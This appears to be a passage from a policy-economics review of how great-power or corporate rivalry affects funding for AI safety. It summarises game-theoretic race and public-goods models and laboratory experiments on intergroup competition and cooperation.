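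A state gains standing from a contribution only if others can see that it paid. A government that founds a safety institute or hosts a summit can expect some credit. One that pays for years of dull work on incident reporting probably gets less, and one that shares a sensitive finding in private gets hardly any. A state that gives for prestige could therefore fund the wrong things. The formula doesn't capture this because every unit in it is equally useful and equally visible. The statistics on rival donors offer some evidence of how much donors compete for standing.

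#### When the two states differ

Now suppose the two states differ. State 1 fears falling behind ($r = 0.5$), state 2 does not care about the contest ($r = 0$), and nobody gains standing. State 1 would stop at a total of 40. State 2 would continue to 60, so supply is 60, the same as without rivalry, and state 2 pays for all of it. More generally, supply is whatever the more willing state would buy alone. Fear of falling behind reduces the total only if it affects both states, or at least the one that would otherwise have paid. The same reasoning applies to a third party outside the rivalry, as the section on third-party funding explains.

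Differences in how much states value the good have a similar effect. With no rivalry, if state 1 has $a = 90$ and state 2 has $a = 30$, supply is 90 instead of 60, and state 1 contributes all of it. Banerjee and colleagues also find that contributions rise as countries' valuations diverge, though they add that overall welfare may fall.

These numbers also illustrate the disagreement between Kindleberger and Snidal. The state with $a = 90$ represents the hegemon, which declines until both states have $a = 60$. Supply then falls from 90 to 60 if the two cannot agree, as Kindleberger feared, but rises to the optimum of 120 if they can, as Snidal hoped. They could also have reached 120 by agreement before the decline, but they had less reason to try, since the joint gain from agreeing was about 4.5 then and is about 23 afterward. The hegemon's decline therefore makes an agreement more valuable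 and its absence more harmful, and hostility matters most if it prevents that agreement.

### Goods for one side only

In the cases so far, the good benefits both rivals. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, allies buy defence that benefits only their own side, and each ally values it more when the opponent looks more dangerous. In the formula, the threat raises $a$. Suppose two allies who do not compete with each other each have $a = 60$ in a quiet period and $a = 90$ in a tense one. Their joint defence rises from 60 to 90, while the best amount for the alliance rises from 120 to 180. Rivalry between blocs therefore increases supply inside the bloc, but the allies still free ride on one another and buy only half the best amount.

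How much each ally should contribute is a further problem. In *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, Chen and Zeckhauser (2016) start from the equilibrium that Olson and Zeckhauser's reasoning predicts without an agreement, in which small members contribute very little. They propose a way to move from there to an efficient supply. Small states would ride cheaply instead of freely, contributing something but less than a uniform rule would require. A large state that insisted on equal sacrifice might get no agreement at all.

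The leader of a bloc may also tolerate free riding to compete with its rival. Krasner argued that the United States allowed western Europe and Japan to depart from free trade after 1945 in order to keep them in its sphere of influence. Without a Soviet rival, the United States might have been less lenient. The Soviet threat made it more generous, but only towards states that the Soviet Union might otherwise have won over.

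*Pecuniary Externality, Ideology and Sphere of Influence* (2022) models this competition for followers. Two superpowers each offer a club good to small countries, which can join only one club and must share its cost. The goods differ in design, and a small country benefits more from a club whose design is closer to its own preferences. The established superpower chooses its design first and cannot change it, but it anticipates the rising superpower's choice. A superpower accepts a design further from its own preferences only when that brings in more members. Small countries can therefore benefit from the rivalry, since a superpower has to offer something that suits them to win their membership. However, the model assumes that small countries don't look ahead, so they don't hold out for a better offer from the rising superpower.

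Applied to AI, these models imply that rivalry would increase each side's spending on the testing arrangements, technical standards and security measures it offers its allies. If the allies publish their results, rivalry increases the supply for everyone, including the rival. If they don't, there is more safety work overall but possibly less that both sides can use, because work reserved for one side takes up specialists who could have done shared work. The two sides may also duplicate each other's work. Division harms standards more than research, since two incompatible standards can be worth less than one of them followed everywhere.

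### What the models leave out

The models predict the direction of the effects and the conditions under which they occur, but not their size. Nobody has measured $r$ or $s$ for the United States and China, and governments have no reason to disclose them. A small change in these values can reverse the result. In the illustration, rivalry with $r = 0.5$ reduces supply if $s$ is 0.4 and increases it if $s$ is 0.6.

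These models also treat the state as a single decision-maker. Harstad shows that domestic political forces influence what nations contribute to global public goods and can make cooperation harder, although a well-designed treaty can make use of some of these forces. A minister may fund safety research because voters are worried about AI, or cut it because an industry complains. The simplification is especially crude for AI, since private companies do much of the safety work and answer to investors and customers as well as to governments.

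Most of these models treat third countries as free riders or leave them out. *Economics for the Global Economic Order* (2023) objects that accounts of great-power rivalry consider only how the great powers supply order and neglect the demand for it. These accounts reduce other countries' interests to choosing a side. A country that buys AI systems from both sides may want common safety tests more than either supplier does, and a large enough group of buyers could insist on them.

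In the two-state illustration, each side chooses only once. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, and one that can see what the other contributes can make its own contribution depend on it. This could support a supply well above 60, even between rivals. It works badly when contributions are hard to observe, as they are when a state does its safety research in secret.

The illustration also leaves out the overlap between safety and capability. Safety work that also improves a state's own AI systems weakens that state less, which lowers $r$ and favours supply. But once the state publishes the work, its rival's systems may improve too. Suppose each state counts a quarter of its rival's benefit from the good as a loss to itself. Each then values the good at $45 \ln G$ instead of $60 \ln G$, and supply without any other form of rivalry drops from 60 to 45. If a state wants its rival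 to adopt the work, as with the prevention of accidents that do harm abroad, the rival's benefit counts as a gain instead, which raises supply.

Finally, the illustration assumes that the resources a state holds back have no effect on the danger. But a state competing over AI may use them to build a more powerful system sooner, with less testing, and so increase the risk to both states.

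## Models of technology races with a shared risk of disaster

A state racing to develop a powerful technology can get there sooner by testing less. In race models, each side divides its effort between speed and safety. More speed improves its chance of winning, and a disaster hurts both sides, whoever caused it. Safety is a shared good because a careful state also protects its rival. But being careful lowers the state's own chance of winning, which matters more to it the more it minds losing. Enmity in these models means how bad a state considers its rival's victory to be.

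Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman started this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams of differing capability each choose a level of safety, once. Safety lowers a team's performance, and the best performer wins for certain. The less safety the winner chose, the likelier a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, restate the result for two states that know each other's capability. Let $\Delta$ be the leader's head start and $\eta$ the enmity, which runs from 0 (a state doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (the rival's victory is as bad as a disaster). The leader's safety level, which is also its probability of avoiding a disaster, is

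$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)$$

With a head start of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of one third, so the risk of disaster is 67 percent. With the same head start, the risk is 40 percent at an enmity of 0.5 and zero at 0.3 or below. The leader cuts safety just enough that the laggard could overtake it only by accepting so much risk that winning would be no better than losing. If the two states are exactly level and know it, both choose a safety level of zero and disaster is certain.

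### When small leads decide the race

That extreme result depends on the assumption that the smallest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. If the two states' performance levels are $k_1$ and $k_2$, state 1 wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}}$$

where $m$ is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if $m = 1$, 73 percent if $m = 10$ and 99 percent if $m = 50$. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety buys little, so states mostly keep it. For most values in the model, risk rises with decisiveness.

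Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as a field matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing key results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It tested one in 1945, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A state's choice depends on how decisive it believes the race to be, so exaggerated claims of progress can make states less careful.

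Learning about the rival can raise or lower the risk, because states relax when they discover they are far apart in capability and cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, the race is riskier when each state knows only its own capability if $m$ is below 6, and riskier when both capabilities are public if $m$ is above 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the United States learned otherwise, in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how a mistaken belief speeds up a race, but it provides little evidence about whether the Americans gave up safety to build faster.

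So far only the winner's safety has mattered. An extension relevant to shared goods covers the case where both states run dangerous tests during the race. Part of each state's spending on safety then protects an outcome it values less, a win by its rival, so free riding and enmity each worsen the other's effect on safety. Suppose that neither state knows how capable it is and that both states' choices count equally. If safety was not already at its maximum, the formula for this case puts it at 55 percent of its earlier level when enmity is 0.9, and at 75 percent when enmity is 0.5.

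### The laggard that still has a chance

In these models each state chooses once, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) the race unfolds over time. Two states advance through three levels of knowledge at unpredictable moments. In each period a state can wait or deploy some version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state at the second level can choose a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe, so waiting to reach that level removes the danger if the rival doesn't win first. Winning is worth 0, a disaster $-1$ and the rival's victory $-e$, where the enmity $e$ lies between 0 and 1.

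Suppose both states are at the second level. If both wait, each expects to lose half the time, at an average cost of $e/2$. A state that deploys the weaker version has some probability $p$ of ending the race at once, including a probability $\delta$ of ending it in disaster. Deploying is worthwhile if

$$\frac{p\,e}{2} > \delta$$

If $p$ is 20 percent and $\delta$ is 1 percent, the state deploys once enmity exceeds 0.1.

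A state that has fallen behind can build the same version only with less understanding, so its risk of disaster might be 11 percent instead of 1 percent. Assume for simplicity that it is sure to lose if it waits. Its expected loss from waiting is then $e$ instead of $e/2$, and it gambles if $0.2e$ exceeds 0.11, that is, if enmity exceeds 0.55. If it had a poorer version with only a 12 percent chance of ending the race, including an 11 percent chance of disaster, it would gamble only if enmity exceeded 0.92.

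In the full model, a laggard with too little chance of winning gives up however hostile it is, and the race is then often at its safest. At moderate enmity, a laggard with better chances also waits, so the danger grows if it catches up and both states start deploying. At high enmity, such a laggard deploys despite the risk while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance at less risk. The leader may also deploy early, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues therefore conclude that the danger is greatest when a rival is hostile, behind, and still able to win. A smaller gap between the powers made the leader lose more by contributing in the contribution models, but here it can make a hostile pair of states safer.

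A third party could help the laggard catch up, or help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading the model as a recommendation to do either. They think it may be more effective to build institutions that foster trust, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying. Their results support building trust, because in their model reducing enmity never raises the risk, while changing the gap between the two sides can raise or lower it.

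### How safety research can raise the risk

People sometimes respond to a safer technology by using it less cautiously, which is called risk compensation. This can happen in a race, for example, when a state can build either a cautious version of a technology or a fast one.

| Version | Chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Risk after safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 2% | 2% |
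| Fast | 60% | 10% | 6% |

Winning is worth 10 to the state, a disaster costs it 100, and its rival's victory costs it $E$. The rival wins whenever the state does not, and a disaster can follow either side's victory. Before the safety research, the two versions are worth

$$\text{cautious: } 4 - 2 - 0.6E \qquad\qquad \text{fast: } 6 - 10 - 0.4E$$

so the fast version pays if $E$ exceeds 30. Safety research then cuts its risk to 6 percent. The fast version is now worth $6 - 6 - 0.4E$, and it pays if $E$ exceeds 10.

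A state with $E = 40$ was already using the fast version, so its risk of disaster falls from 10 percent to 6. A state with $E = 20$ switches from the cautious version to the fast one, and its risk rises from 2 percent to 6. Its expected payoff still improves from $-10$ to $-8$, but its rival faces three times the risk and loses more often, and bystanders bear the extra risk without any benefit.

Making the fast version only somewhat safer can increase the risk of disaster. The state with $E = 20$ switches to the fast version as soon as that version's risk drops below 8 percent. The state's own risk then jumps from 2 percent to nearly 8 percent, and falls back below 2 percent only when the fast version becomes safer than the cautious one was.

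Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. With enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version if the risk of disaster from it is above about 20 percent, and both always use it if the risk is below about 17 percent. Reducing the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely. With higher enmity, states use the dangerous version even at greater risk, so safety research is more likely to help. Sharing safety research with a rival is most clearly useful when enmity is high, but governments are also least inclined to share it then.

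They suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a finding until they have made enough progress to reduce the danger substantially. Another option is to make the weaker, cautious version safer. In the example above, a state with $E = 32$ uses the fast version at a risk of 10 percent. If research cuts the cautious version's risk from 2 percent to 1, the fast version is worthwhile only if $E$ exceeds 35, so the state goes back to the cautious version and its risk falls to 1 percent.

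### A pact to share knowledge

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, looked for a bargain that rivals would keep without anyone to enforce it. In their model, two states pay for research and build up knowledge of AI. Each discovery is useful immediately and has a small chance of producing "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives its discoverer a lasting advantage. Research also causes occasional failures that harm both states.

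Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing. The laggard gives up the prize but receives a growing stock of knowledge without doing the research itself. Fewer failures occur because only one state is experimenting and it has already tested what it shares.

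Paying the laggard money to stop racing would often not work. The leader's advantage would grow while it paid, until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will keep racing. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the pact.

Whether the pact holds therefore depends on the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. When the everyday benefits of AI are moderately large and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the pact holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader is confident enough of winning to keep its discoveries to itself.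 Lowering the stakes can make the pact fail, because a leader that fears losing less has less reason to share. If everyday benefits are very large, the pact fails whatever the gap, and AI may already be useful enough for this case to apply.

The pact can sometimes survive without inspectors. It can survive secret research by the laggard if transformative AI is many steps away or failures are common or severe. It can also survive when the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, in which case the leader hands over knowledge on a fixed schedule. Stafford and Trager tested these two cases separately, so the results do not cover a case where neither side can see what the other is doing.

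Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The superpowers made that bargain with other countries after they had the weapons themselves. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting the laggard's role in a similar bargain over AI. The model also leaves out spending on safety, although they expect that a state without a competitor would feel less pressure to cut it.

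### When rivals hold back by themselves

Calls in 2026 to slow the development of AI prompted new models of whether competitors could hold back without a government forcing them to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g < 1$. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety knowledge can handle. It can then strike at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

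A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Suppose for simplicity that a race brings disaster at a constant rate $\lambda$. If both firms slow to the pace of safety knowledge, each gives up profit growth of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If only one slows while the other races regardless, it gives up $(1-g)\alpha$. These two costs divide the possibilities:

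| Rate of disaster $\lambda$ | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Only racing |
| Between the two | Racing or restraint |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Only restraint |

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. If the rival's progress does more harm, so that $\beta = 1.5$, the lower line drops to 0.25 and the upper one stays at 1. Stronger rivalry makes restraint possible in more cases, because two racing firms cancel out more of each other's gains. In those added cases a race is also possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The table assumes capabilities are not already far ahead of safety. If they are, the firms would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing.

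Faster safety progress lowers both lines, to 0.1 and 0.2 if $g = 0.9$. Safety research then favours restraint, unlike in the argument about risk compensation, because the two models describe different kinds of research. In Stafford and colleagues' model, research makes a dangerous version of the technology somewhat less dangerous, which tempts states to use it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, research raises the level of capability that firms can reach without danger, so they lose less by staying within that level. Nobody in their model chooses or pays for $g$, so a third party that funded safety research would be raising it from outside.

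Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a new system, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. In part of the middle range, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the firms could shorten it. This benefit from sharing information conflicts with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that public knowledge is dangerous in a decisive race. The results differ because Emery-Xu and colleagues' states choose only once, so a state that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners. When rivals can keep responding to each other, each can use the same knowledge to make its restraint depend on the other's.

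*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Two states each decide once whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of the technology, which is ruinous for both. A pausing state is slower but can still win, and its win carries no such risk. "Pausing" in this model is therefore closer to careful development than to a ban.

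Let $C$ be the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. For two equally capable states, the model's formulas give the following thresholds. When $C$ is between the thresholds, the states may both race or both pause, depending on whether they trust each other.

| Situation | Both race if $C$ is below | Both pause if $C$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, small leads matter a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
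| Winner takes all, outcome less certain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, small leads matter a lot | 0.8 | 5.9 |

These thresholds are low if losing control could mean human extinction, so on these numbers the obstacle would more often be distrust than a true conflict of interest. This changes when one state is ahead. Suppose $C = 2$ in the first situation, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then pauses, but the laggard, which again has a chance of winning, races because doing so raises that chance from 12 percent to 38. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that states now take $C$ more seriously. These are evidence of rising concern, but not of how a government would weigh a disaster against defeat by its rival.

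### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Competitors may cut safety because they want to win, or because part of the risk they create falls on others. Only the second motive is ordinary free riding. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two motives in a model of three AI companies. Each company decides how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable, while its safety effort stays fixed. Delay generally lowers the risk, because safety knowledge has more time to build up. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated risk for a company to accept it.

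| Reason for hurrying | Reduction in risk it adds to the requirement |
|---|---|
| The benefits arrive sooner | 0.25% |
| The company counts only a third of the risk it adds | 0.50% |
| A head start improves its chance of the prize | 7.5% |

A racing company therefore requires a reduction of about 8.3 percent, while a rule binding all three would require only 0.25 percent. The race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under the common rule, development takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

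Removing the contest for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 12 percent. Making each company count all the risk from its own research, while leaving the contest in place, lowers it to 33 percent. The two motives magnify each other, so the contest's share of the total depends on which one Gan removes first. The share is 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, an average of 65 percent. If the race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the average falls to 44 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research. Gan then set the strength of the contest to produce the 75 percent, so the 7.5 percent is what the other two motives leave unexplained, not a measurement of how much companies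 want to win.

Risk compensation also occurs in this model, but it is milder. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 63 percent. Because the companies speed up in response, it falls only to 66 percent. In the cases with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. Companies in this model can adjust their speed by small amounts, whereas a state in the earlier example switches from one version to another.

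If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the safety that the rule would bring. Adding a fourth company would raise the required reduction in risk from 8.3 percent to 10.6 percent. If the same holds between countries, a third party that built its own frontier AI to have a say in safety might increase the pressure it wanted to reduce.

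Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, since nobody could then get ahead. The result leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same publications.

### What each result depends on

| Model | Competition cuts safety most when | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Rivals are close, know it, and fear losing | The best performer always wins |
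| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Small leads decide the race and enmity is high | States choose once and cannot respond |
| Stafford and colleagues | Enmity is high and the laggard can still win | Waiting eventually makes the technology safe |
| Stafford and Trager | The gap is too small or too large for a pact | States can hand over knowledge in measured amounts |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The risk of disaster is low, or rivals can hide progress | Safety advances at a speed nobody chooses |
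| Roussel and colleagues | States fear defeat more than loss of control | Pausing removes all risk and a pausing state can still win |
| Gan | Arriving first matters a great deal for the prize | Safety effort is fixed and the racing speed is an input |

In the rows for Stafford and Trager, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan, "cutting safety" means developing faster than safety knowledge allows, since nobody in those models chooses how much to spend on safety. In models where states do make a choice about safety, they choose how carefully to build their own systems. None of the models includes a state's decision about how much to pay for research that its rival could also use. The models therefore explain why a rival might ignore good safety research more directly than why it might fail to fund any.

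The models also assume that the players know the odds and calculate correctly. Real people may do neither, so experiments that put human players in a race, such as Fernández Domingos and Han's, are a useful check.

Finally, in every model that lets a state choose its level of safety, more safety slows the state down. The models therefore leave out safety work that also makes systems more capable, and apply best to precautions that only add time, such as longer testing before a system is used.

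## Experiments on competition, safety and giving

Some experiments put people in a race and record how much risk they take. Others test whether competition makes people more willing to pay for something they share. The answer depends heavily on whether they share it only with their own side or also with the rival.

### A race for two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of online volunteers to play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 tokens more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further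 won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

Players who won or tied a race could lose all their earnings from it if they had chosen Unsafe. The probability of this loss was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. If it was 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

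The main analysis covers 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56 percent in both groups. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a separate choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

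The payoffs suggest why the maximum risk made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length under these rules, and the opponent always chooses Safe. The player can then expect to earn the following number of tokens:

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
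| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Against a careful opponent, a player can break the tie and win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move, which adds little risk even when the maximum risk is set at its highest level, 90 percent. The player doesn't need to play Unsafe every time, which would be ruinous at that level.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10 percent maximum risk after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other groups. But the three groups played at different times and came from different places. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The maximum risk had no significant effect in regressions that control for nationality, age and sex.

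The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one regression, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 2.4, enough to raise a 45 percent chance to 66 percent. The effect was smaller in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

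The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern tended to reverse, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The rules also give players who are behind a reason other than fear of defeat to choose Unsafe. Losers can't suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up can collect the extra 1.4 tokens a round without risk.

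Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment can't directly support this, because they never varied the competition. Every participant had an opponent and played for the same prize. People without a rival might have chosen Unsafe just as often for the extra tokens.

The risk was also private, unlike in the race models. A reckless winner lost only their own money, so playing carefully protected nobody else. The results are therefore some evidence of how people react to a rival's risk-taking, but not of whether they would pay for safety that also benefits the rival.

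### Groups that compete for a prize

Experiments on group competition vary the rivalry between groups whose members contribute to a common pot. Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport (2001), in *Egalitarian vs. Proportional Profit Sharing Rules in Multi-Level Collective Action Problems*, put 48 students at the University of Arizona into groups of four. In each of 80 rounds, every student received 50 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Each token contributed returned half a token to every member, so it was worth two tokens to the group but half a token to the person who gave it. The computer reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

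A third of the students played only this game. For the rest, two groups also competed for a prize of 208 tokens, and each group's chance of winning was its share of the two groups' total contributions. The winners split the prize equally in one version and in proportion to each member's contribution in the other.

| Version | Tokens given if everyone maximised earnings | Average given | Average in the last ten rounds |
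|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 0 | 13.6 | 8.7 |
| Competition, prize split equally | 6.5 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| Competition, prize split by contribution | 45.5 | 39.3 | 40.1 |

Competition greatly reduced free riding. Giving declined over the 80 rounds without competition, as it usually does in such experiments, but stayed near 40 tokens to the end with a proportional prize.

Some of this increase has little to do with groups. Let $x_i$ be a member's contribution, $X_k$ the group's total and $X$ the total of both groups. When the winners split the prize by contribution, a member can expect to receive

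$$\frac{X_k}{X} \times \frac{x_i}{X_k} \times 208 = \frac{x_i}{X} \times 208$$

The group's total cancels out of each person's expected earnings. On average, the prize pays like a lottery among eight individuals in which every token given buys a ticket, so the version with the most giving provides the least evidence about loyalty to a side.

The version with an equal split is a better test. A student interested only in money would have given 6.5 tokens, and students gave 18 more than that on average. But students in the game without competition also gave 13.6 more than self-interest predicts. If that ordinary generosity carries over, rivalry accounts for only about 4 extra tokens, or 6 in the last ten rounds, and the rest of the increase comes from the prize. *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* disputes that competition between groups has any effect of its own. Gunnthorsdottir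 and Rapoport warn that they ran each version in only one session, so they have only one independent observation of each.

Several other laboratory experiments have found more cooperation within groups that compete. This fits the theory of alliances, in which a common opponent makes allies spend more on defence. But in the Arizona experiment, the rival group got nothing from the pot, and every contribution reduced that group's chance of winning. That makes the pot a club good, closer to a test suite shared among allies than to published safety research.

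### Helping one's own side and harming the other

When helping one's own group also hurts the other, observers can't tell generosity from hostility. *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) describes a game designed to separate the two motives. Each member of two groups receives some money and can keep it or pay into either of two pots. Both pots benefit the giver's own group, but the second also takes money from the other group.

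People paid almost exclusively into the first pot. When group members could talk to one another before playing, they gave more to their own side but did no more harm to the other. In a later experiment, in which two groups of three played repeatedly, giving players a way to help their own side without harming the other significantly reduced conflict between the groups.

These groups existed only in the laboratory, so their members had little reason to dislike the rival group. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, instead recruited football fans and supporters of political parties. They also added a version of the game closer to the problem of shared goods, in which people can help their own group in a way that also helps the rival group or in a way that doesn't.

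Most people were still reluctant to take money from the other side, except when they objected to that side on moral grounds. Stronger enmity between the groups made people more likely to withhold help but did not generally make them more willing to do active harm.

Similarly, a government with a new safety method can publish it, which helps its own companies and the rival's, or keep it for its own side. If officials behave like the fans in Weisel and Böhm's study, hostility would lead to more secrecy well before it led to sabotage. But the fans could withhold help without any loss to their own group, while a government that keeps a method from its rival may lose some protection itself.

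Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018), in *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*, found that people cooperate less with their own group when doing so harms outsiders. The students' enthusiasm for their own side in the Arizona experiment may therefore depend partly on the setting. They were competing for a prize that somebody had to lose, and may not have thought of their contributions as hurting anyone.

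### Local pots and world pots

In other experiments, people choose between a good for a small group and one for a much larger group. In Buchan, Grimalda and colleagues' *Globalization and human cooperation* (2009), members of the public in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran divided ten tokens among three accounts. They kept the tokens they put in the personal account. The researchers doubled each token in the local account and divided it among four people from the same area. They tripled each token in the world account and divided it among twelve people, including some from other countries.

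| Account | Return to the giver from one token | Total return to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1 | 1 |
| Local | 0.5 | 2 |
| World | 0.25 | 3 |

The world account produced the most in total but returned the least to the giver. Buchan and colleagues found that people in more globalised countries, and people with more international connections in their own lives, gave more to the world account relative to the local one. A 2023 follow-up, *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, found that people who identified with the world as a whole also gave more to local and national pots. People who give more to the world therefore don't always give less to their own country, at least in their general habits.

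A local option can draw money away from a global one. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (2025) describes an online experiment with 1,401 people in which a pot paid out only if contributions reached a target. Adding a local pot undermined global cooperation, and a larger reward for global cooperation restored it. This could happen without anyone disliking the other groups. By analogy, safety arrangements among allies could draw effort away from worldwide ones even if the allies did not want to exclude anyone.

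Nationality alone also affects cooperation. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports an experiment in which 18,411 people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. They cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, to a similar degree in every nation. The gap was similar whether their decisions were private or public, so a wish to look generous did not close it. The researchers suggest that this preference may be an obstacle to global public goods. Because people show it even toward countries with which their own has no particular quarrel, rivalry would explain only some of the reluctance to help a rival state.

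In these experiments, competition makes people contribute more to goods that belong to their own side. They seldom pay to harm the other side, but they are less willing to help it, especially when relations are hostile. None of the experiments varied whether groups were competing while letting their members contribute to a fund that served both groups. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether rivalry reduces the supply of a public good, and it would not be hard to run.

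### What voters think of a rival's gain

Governments that share safety work with a rival also have to answer to people at home. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024), in *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*, ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China on how a possible shift in power between the two countries affects support for freer trade between them. They expected people in a rising power to be more willing to cooperate than people in a declining one, because the rising power will have more say over the rules. The results support this, as Chinese citizens were more favourable than Americans. But trade is weak evidence about public goods, because a country can shut others out of trade.

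The 2019 survey experiment *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested American opinion more directly. All respondents read that an AI arms race with China was beginning, and some also read a short news article. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The statement on cooperation mentioned common safety standards and joint work between laboratories.

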